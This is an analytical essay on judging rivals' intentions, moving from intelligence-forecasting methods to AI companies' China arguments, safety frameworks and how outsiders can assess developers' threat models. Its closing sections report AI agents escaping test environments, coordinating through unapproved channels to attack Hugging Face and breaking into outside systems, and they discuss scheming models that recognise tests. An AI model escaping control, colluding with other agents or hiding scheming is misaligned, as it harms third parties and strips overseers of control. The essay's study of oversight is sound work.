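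In a survey of officials, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence. Any government could afford to try the training, but a survey cannot show whether officials would remember the lesson in a crisis. Few of the questions directly tested how well officials read intentions. One asked whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, which depended on how the fighting went as well as on what both governments wanted.

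### Stating probabilities

In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

Numbers would have prevented that misunderstanding, but they don't seem to improve the underlying judgments. Friedman had some officials choose from phrases such as "almost certain" instead of giving percentages, and they were about as overconfident as the others. The main benefit of numbers is that people can check them later.

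Even then, the forecast has to be specific. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too vague for the researchers to say clearly whether they had come true. A forecast that there is a 70 percent chance a rival is hostile would be hard to score. An analyst could instead estimate the chance that the rival will call up its reservists by 1 June, then estimate it again assuming the rival is planning an attack. A series of such forecasts would test the analyst's picture of the rival, though only indirectly.

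### Scoring rival explanations

Analysts who look for evidence for a favourite explanation will usually find plenty, but much of it fits other explanations equally well. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, makes this point in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* and recommends weighing all plausible explanations at the same time. Few people can keep several explanations and all the evidence in their heads, so analysts list these in a table. They look mainly for evidence that contradicts an explanation, and prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it.

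Suppose a rival has announced a two-week exercise near the border. It may be exercising, bluffing to win concessions, or preparing to attack.

| Observation | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops gather near the border | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Officers on the radio talk about an exercise | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Reservists stay on after the two weeks | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
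| Blood supplies reach field hospitals in secret | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

The first two observations don't help to choose between the explanations, although an analyst who already believed it was an exercise might have counted both as support. The secrecy of the blood supplies is evidence against a bluff, because a government that wanted to frighten its neighbour would let the neighbour see them. An attack is the only explanation that has no evidence against it.

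Counting contradictions can also mislead analysts, because it leaves out how likely each explanation was at the start. Suppose an analyst began with an 80 percent chance of an exercise, 15 percent for a bluff and 5 percent for an attack, and that reservists would stay on in 10 percent of exercises, 60 percent of bluffs and 90 percent of preparations for attack. After the first three observations, Bayes's rule gives about 37 percent for an exercise, 42 percent for a bluff and 21 percent for an attack. An analyst who only counted contradictions would have rejected the exercise, even though it is still more likely than the attack.

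Possible deception also makes intentions hard to assess, because almost any evidence fits the theory that a rival is planning an attack and hiding it well. A suspicious analyst may therefore never rule that theory out.

Experiments with the method have had mixed results. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that it reduced bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same intake. The trained group was better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate.

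Simple arithmetic helped much more. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaging them across analysts reduced the error by 61 percent. Neither experiment tested judgments of a real government's intentions, for which there may be no agreed figures for analysts to combine.

Some practitioners value structured methods anyway. One CIA veteran, quoted in CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, took about twenty years to fully appreciate them as a safeguard against relying on his own thinking and his boss's opinion. Writing out the alternatives may well prevent some careless mistakes, but we can't tell from his experience how many.

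### Devil's advocates and red teams

American intelligence also missed the 1973 war. On the day of the attack, the CIA wrote in a bulletin that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby, the new director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus among analysts. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) describes what became of the idea.

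Colby's staff spent most of 1974 on a proposal and interviewed senior intelligence managers, who mostly disliked it. Some said that a person whose job is to disagree takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is playing a role. One asked what a policymaker should do with a second opinion the agencies had no reason to think correct. The staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. Marchio found no record that Colby ever made a decision.

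Richard Shryock, who had led the official review of the 1973 failure, thought the challenger should help analysts rather than send policymakers a rival report. He wanted someone who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current intelligence. In a passage quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Betts later made the similar point that experts usually predict better but "in unusual situations the nonexpert may do better". However, officials may not recognise an unusual situation until it is over.

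In 1976, outside teams challenged government analysts on three subjects. The teams on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked with the analysts constructively and without publicity. The team on Soviet objectives, the Team B led by Richard Pipes, produced what Marchio calls a polemic. This may be partly because of who was on the team, but it is also much harder to agree on what data would settle a question about a government's aims than one about a missile's accuracy.

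Two days after the September 2001 attacks, the CIA's director ordered the creation of a *Red Cell*, a group that would think unconventionally about any subject. Its reports were supposed to provoke thought rather than give an authoritative assessment, so it would be unfair to judge them by how many came true. The same goes for a 1986 paper that argued an Iranian victory over Iraq might reduce the threat from Iran. Iran did not win, so the argument was never tested.

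Challenge groups have therefore worked on intentions, but the evidence is a handful of episodes with no comparison cases. In 1982 a review panel called the record of devil's advocacy mixed. People ordered to look for objections may still miss the right one. Israel's experience in 2023 is discouraging because its red teams examined the belief that Hamas was deterred and largely agreed with it.

### Asking the other side

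Leaders who distrust their analysts can talk to the rival themselves. The evidence on such talks does concern intentions, but it comes mainly from a few famous meetings. Chamberlain came to trust Hitler, and Reagan came to trust Gorbachev with much better reason. Neither man's impression would have been much use unless he also knew what the other leader was doing.

Contacts at lower levels can mislead too. On 3 October 1973 the CIA reported a Syrian officer's opinion that his country was massing troops because it feared an Israeli attack. Syria attacked three days later. The officer may have been lying or may have believed what he said, just as most Egyptian officers believed they were on an exercise.

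Contact may do more to correct mistakes about facts, such as the Soviet belief that the Americans knew how fragile their own missile silos were. Engineers from the two countries might have corrected this mistake, but the Americans would have had to discuss the weaknesses of their missiles, and the Soviets would have had to believe them.

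## How sound are AI developers' beliefs about their rivals' intentions?

Companies that develop advanced AI also plan around what they think their rivals intend. Many American developers say that China is racing for decisive superiority in AI, and use this claim to argue for export controls, public money or lighter regulation. Several also believe that if they slowed down for safety, rival companies would carry on. This second belief has changed their *safety frameworks*, the published policies that set out which safeguards each dangerous capability requires.

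A developer could judge its competitors' intentions correctly but misjudge China's. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race is mostly among American companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, set out its view of China in *2028* (May 2026). The company expects transformative AI to arrive by 2028, and argues that the political systems that lead in AI will shape the rules for using it. It worries most about the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI could do that work instead.

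As evidence of the Party's motives, Anthropic cites the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and computer chips, its mass surveillance in Xinjiang, and its hacking of foreign companies and governments. Chinese military strategists also hope to use AI to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

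Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data they need but too few advanced chips. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says the laboratories keep up by smuggling chips, by renting them in data centres abroad, and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They get those outputs through thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies.

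In the first scenario, the United States stops these practices and leads by 12 to 24 months, which gives democracies time to set the rules. In the second, it does not act, and by 2028 Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then adopts AI faster in its economy and army, and sells cheap systems around the world. Anthropic also fears that companies in a close race would skip safety tests. It wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they would go best if the United States had a large lead.

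### How much would a lead matter?

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questioned seven assumptions in Anthropic's paper. Most of his objections concern how quickly AI will matter, and few concern what China wants. Anthropic says a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks, but Ding's research found that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI spreads as slowly, a lead in 2028 would decide little, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls would matter more, including the risk that China builds its own advanced chip industry sooner.

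Ding also doubts that China would be quicker to adopt AI. The country has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

Earlier technologies may be a poor guide if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI. Ding responds with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's output. That is weak evidence about a technology that is changing so quickly. He also teases Anthropic for postponing its forecast, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. But the newer forecast, that it will arrive by 2028, is compatible with the earlier one.

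The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that no lead in AI would last, because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. This is a large exception, because Anthropic's case depends on those machines. Anthropic agrees with Arbel and Tokson that the contest has no finish line.

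Anthropic and Graylin disagree about how far the United States is ahead of China in AI, though either estimate is compatible with almost any Chinese intention. Anthropic says the lead is at least several months. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, says it has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened its chip controls.

### What does China want from AI?

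In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology and defence circles. The government's later plans are less dramatic. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking workforce, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one programme, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would probably require.

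China's published plans are better evidence of its aims than a reassuring speech to foreigners would be, because Chinese officials and companies take their instructions from them. Beijing could still have left its real aims out, knowing that foreigners read the plans too, and a secret programme remains possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that neither the United States nor China has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

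Some Chinese company leaders have more ambitious goals than the state's plans set out. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Eddie Wu of Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues report in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that an American think tank used his announcement to argue against a pause. But Wu was speaking for a company that needs investors and customers, and some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI.

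Spending is harder to interpret. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted, this gap would suggest modest aims. They cannot, so China might spend about the same amount whether its aims were modest or ambitious.

China's response when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell it H200 chips is more informative. The Chinese government made companies ask permission to buy them. In spring 2026, Graylin cited remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that Nvidia had not yet sold any. If the Chinese government thought 2028 would be decisive, it would probably have let companies buy the chips. A government preparing for decades of competition might restrict purchases to protect its own chipmakers, especially if its companies could still rent American chips in South-East Asia.

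China's military use of AI is also weak evidence of whether it wants dominance or fears falling behind, because either motive would lead it to put AI into its army. The United States is doing the same. Graylin mentions reports that American forces used a Claude model to plan operations against Iran, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said of military AI that "speed wins".

There is good evidence that China's leaders want to be among the strongest in AI and would use it for repression and war, but only weak evidence that they are racing for a single, decisive breakthrough. Anthropic mostly makes the first claim. Its critics are often answering people who make stronger claims, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese "global dominance" the greatest risk of AI.

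### Who gains from the China argument?

American companies have cited competition with China to argue for government funding and against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

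These examples come from Transformer, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. The researchers also read OpenAI's 2025 comments to the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes similar but milder language from Anthropic and Google.

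Companies draw opposite conclusions from the rivalry between the United States and China. Anthropic wants the government to keep American chips out of China, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company would benefit from the policy it proposes, since Nvidia would have more customers and Anthropic's Chinese competitors would have fewer chips.

A commercial motive does not make a claim false, and some officials seem to have held the belief sincerely. Members of the Biden administration told reporters in private that they judged every move by whether it would keep China from getting there first. But many had learned about AI from people with a stake in it. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired a 2021 commission that urged much higher military spending on AI, and many of its members were industry insiders. Ding adds that several former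 Biden officials now work for Anthropic, and that other experts who might criticise the company hope to work there.

### The cost of being wrong about China

Some reasons to worry about Chinese AI do not depend on a race. Chinese companies compete fiercely with each other, but Graylin accepts that the state can direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake. A Chinese regulation may require laboratories to report software vulnerabilities to the government. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find and exploit such vulnerabilities by itself, so Ding sees some validity in the company's fear of what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like it first.

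Carelessness could cause harm even without hostile intent. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anyone can download many of the Chinese models and remove any safeguards they have.

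The lead Anthropic proposes could alarm China. It may seem like insurance that would help if China were hostile and do little harm if it were not, but that reasoning leaves out this risk, as did Richard Perle's argument for arming against the Soviet Union. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it is already racing. There is a little evidence of such an effect. When the Trump administration published its Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

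The two governments have since begun to talk. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the United States, both sides agreed to that name. The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", a name that fits Chinese plans, which treat AI as a broad economic technology. The two sides were to hold the next exchange by November.

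Either side can agree to talk without giving up much, so its agreement is weak evidence of its aims. Accepting inspections of large data centres would be much stronger evidence. Still, the governments agreed to this dialogue even though the United States lacked the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks would make such talks most productive.

### OpenAI's fear of Google

OpenAI grew out of a fear about a rival's intentions. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop advanced AI anyway, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading London laboratory, the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because he thought its leaders wanted one mind to rule the world. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made these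 emails public.

Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not write their emails about Google's DeepMind for publication, so the emails are better evidence of their beliefs than a lobbying document would be. But Altman was also seeking Musk's support, which gave him some reason to emphasise a danger that Musk already feared. Neither man offered much evidence of what DeepMind meant to do. In 2017 Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A company determined to keep a decisive lead would be unlikely to have published it, though Google may not have realised its value.

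By September 2017, OpenAI's founders had begun to suspect each other. That month Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Elon Musk that they had started OpenAI to avoid a dictatorship by whoever controlled AGI, and objected that his proposed structure could give him that control. A few years later, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left and founded Anthropic. Google's competitors multiplied partly because people did not trust whoever was ahead, and each new company gave the others another reason to hurry.

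### Competitors in the safety frameworks

Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down unless governments stepped in.

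Anthropic's new policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might be less safe. This is possible, since the most careful company would lose its influence over the technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, summarises the policy's appendix on commitments related to competitors in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to his summary, Anthropic still promises to put safety first if it is in the lead. If competitors have strong safeguards, it plans at least to match them, but it would not delay a release if it made a considerable effort and failed. The appendix remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

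OpenAI had added its own clause in April 2025, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages severe risks. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, so the clause may be changed or removed.

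OpenAI's clause depends on something a rival has already done, and outsiders could at least see that the rival had released a system. Anthropic gave up its pledge because of what it expected rivals to do, which is harder to check. Its forecast may well be right, but once a company announces that it will not stop alone, its competitors have less reason to think that stopping would achieve anything.

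### When does it pay to hold back?

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to ask when a state should pause work on superintelligence. A much simpler version of their model also works for two companies. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0. If both companies pause, or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A company that races alone always wins. If at least one races, there is a 15 percent chance (the figure in the original model) of a catastrophe, which would reduce each company's payoff by *C*.

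If its rival is sure to pause, a company can expect 0.5 from pausing too and 0.85 − 0.15*C* from racing, so it should pause if *C* is above about 2.3. If the rival is sure to race, the company should race as well, because the danger is the same either way and only racing gives it a chance of winning. When it is unsure, it should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above

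0.425 / (0.075 + 0.15*C*).

| Cost of a catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 81% |
| 5 times | 52% |
| 10 times | 27% |

Two companies that each put the cost at five times the value of winning would both be better off pausing, but they will still race if each thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the other will pause. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes the related point that a rush to pull a wooden horse through the gates does not prove that having one is in anyone's interest.

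The full model gives some support to Anthropic's argument about China, because the temptation to race is strongest when two states are nearly level. In another case, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, but the state behind sees a chance to overtake and cuts corners. So a large American lead might make American companies more careful and Chinese companies less careful.

Companies have had few chances to find out whether their rivals would hold back. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress and promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. His pledge is only weak evidence against the belief that rivals won't follow a company that holds back, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on its best model.

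### How far does the Cold War comparison go?

People now infer Chinese intentions from Chinese AI models much as American analysts inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet weapons. In both cases, some of those who warned of the threat already wanted the policies that it seemed to justify. Many American analysts also overlooked disputes among Soviet leaders, and Graylin thinks Washington makes a similar mistake when it treats competing Chinese companies as one state project.

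The comparison works less well because AI companies also build for customers. Intercontinental missiles have no civilian customers, so a government that builds a thousand of them must expect some military or political use, or at least want to keep its factories busy. An AI company may release a stronger model simply because it will sell. The Chinese company MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, and Alibaba gives models away to attract customers to its cloud service. These companies would behave in much the same way whether or not Beijing wanted to dominate the world.

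Rivals in AI also use each other's products. Cursor, an American company, built a coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. American engineers can download and test many Chinese models, which no American analyst could do with a Soviet missile. But analysts could count missile silos in satellite images, while tests of AI models are imprecise and often misleading, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Misjudging capability may therefore be easier now than it was in the later Cold War.

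A developer that hurries because it has misread a rival might also lose control of an AI system that develops aims of its own, even if the rival never meant to race. Nuclear planners did not have to worry about this with their missiles.

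## How can outsiders assess the threat models AI developers use internally?

AI developers also have to plan for dangers that don't come from their rivals. A developer's *threat model* is its account of who or what could cause harm, how, and how likely that is. A customer might misuse the product, an insider might steal it, or the developer's own model might do something nobody asked for. Developers publish a lot about these dangers, but outsiders need other evidence to find out whether developers believe what they publish and act on it.

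One danger is *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is checking four claims about OpenAI's models. The claims are that training did not reward models for subverting their developer, that even demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If the claim about detection is false, OpenAI has much less reason to believe that its models have never tried to subvert it.

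Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its AI agents are escaping their test environments, and then sees no sign of it. It should lower its estimate to about 4 percent if its monitoring would catch 90 percent of escapes, but only to about 26 percent if its monitoring would catch 20 percent. An outsider who hears that the company has seen no escapes therefore needs to know what share of them its monitoring would catch.

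### Which evidence deserves the most weight?

The best evidence of what a company believes is what its staff wrote to each other before anything went wrong. Courts can force companies to release these documents, as happened with the OpenAI founders' emails about Google. But they usually come out years later, and lawyers choose the ones that help their case.

Regulators can demand documents sooner, though they may not get many. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. The state says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, that it received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. None of these would show what OpenAI's staff had told each other. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

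Evaluators working inside a company can learn more, and early enough for it to be useful. In 2025 the nonprofit METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on this private evidence, but readers could not check the evidence. Evaluators are a weaker source than documents a company is compelled to release, because the company chooses the evaluators and what they see.

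Employees who speak out can reveal disagreements that a company's publications omit. But they may know only their own part of the company, and some have grievances. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

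Incident reports are more useful for testing a threat model than for finding out what it was. They describe what went wrong, but the company usually writes them after it knows the outcome. AI companies have also often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

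The weakest evidence is what companies publish voluntarily: safety frameworks, risk reports, and the system cards that describe a new model's tests. These documents are a form of declaratory policy. They can run to hundreds of pages and contain a lot of real information, but the company decides what goes in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of his own company's reports, "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

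A published statement deserves more weight if the company could be punished for getting it wrong. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model by more than a month to protect its models better against theft. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company could see the old or new date. The blogger still believes that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which the blogger takes to be the same one. This time the company's reasons included improving the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

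### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. Under the code, they give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model, but the public may see only summaries. They also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions.

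California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks when they release a new model. They must also submit summaries to the state of how they assess the risk from using models internally. The problems of 2026 began with internal use. The Act protects employees who report serious dangers, but doesn't require an outside audit.

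Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The Act counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody, though a separate category covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A company could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it. When California sued OpenAI, it relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances.

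New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Some members of Congress have proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies.

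### Five questions to ask

Earlier misjudgements of governments and armed groups suggest what to ask about a company's stated threat model.

- **Who inside the company holds it?** A safety framework may be a compromise between people who fear different things, as the Soviet missile programme partly was.
- **When did they write it?** American analysts in the 1980s quoted Soviet statements that were twenty years old. AI companies change their policies much faster.
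- **What evidence would count against it?** Months without an incident may prove as little as Hamas's restraint did before October 2023.
- **Do spending and plans match it?** A company that expects its agents to escape should be paying people to watch them.
- **Who gains if others believe it?** A warning may attract investors or regulation that hurts a competitor, and a reassurance may keep regulators away.

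A policy's date matters because its contents can change while its name stays the same. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under third-level safeguards without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth level. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had defined the fourth level's capability thresholds. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website did not mention dropping the promise, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

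### What the companies expected before summer 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment. Hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which lasted about two and a half days. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The news agency Anadolu reported that three organisations were affected and that the tests went back to April.

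Both companies had already written about the risk from their own models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) described seriously harmful scheming as "a future risk category" rather than an imminent danger from its deployed systems. OpenAI reported that special training had cut covert actions by one of its models from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in tests, but warned that models sometimes recognise a test, which might make the results look too good. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic judged the risk that its model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not negligible.

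OpenAI's reassurance was about deployed models, the ones its customers use, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. OpenAI could therefore have been right about its deployed models while underestimating the danger from its experimental ones.

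OpenAI's monitoring also seems to have been inadequate for the danger. California's complaint, which no court has tested, alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If OpenAI could miss an attack by hundreds of its own agents, the fact that it had detected no earlier escapes was weak evidence that there had been none.

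It is harder to say whether the incidents disproved Anthropic's assessment, because nobody was hurt and the assessment was about catastrophes. A company could have dozens of smaller incidents and still rate the risk of catastrophe very low. To make such a rating testable, the company would have to say in advance which incidents would lead it to revise it. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders can learn little from that number without knowing what OpenAI counts as losing control, and California says the company refused to give full details.

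Staff may also have been more worried than their employer's publications suggested. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will very soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control. Some may have reached this view only after the attack, so their statement does not prove that OpenAI ignored its own experts.

### What they said and did afterwards

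OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It said highly capable agents without proper safeguards could now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions nobody had directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Less than a year earlier, an OpenAI post had described seriously harmful scheming as a future problem. The agents may not have been scheming in OpenAI's sense, but the danger from its models had arrived sooner than the post suggested.

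People described the attack in ways that suited them. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", which made its lack of preparation easier to excuse. It also said that every major laboratory had found similar problems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). California's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable", which helps his lawsuit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and used it to support rules for the whole industry.

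The attorney general seems right about the danger in general. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for almost ten years, and it was testing these models' hacking skills when they escaped. OpenAI may have had less reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate.

OpenAI said it was strengthening its controls on agents, testing them in more isolated environments and spending significantly more on stopping bad behaviour quickly. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Outsiders can check this promise whenever someone else discovers an incident first, but to check the spending claim they would need OpenAI to publish a figure.

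Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait does not apply to research on safety, security or alignment. Since much research could serve both purposes, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic classifies each project to tell whether it was following the rule.

Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the researchers wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident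 or missing key details.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and edited the report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

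### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access to Anthropic, much like an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control what they publish, disclose the limits of their access, and have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not meet the last condition. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

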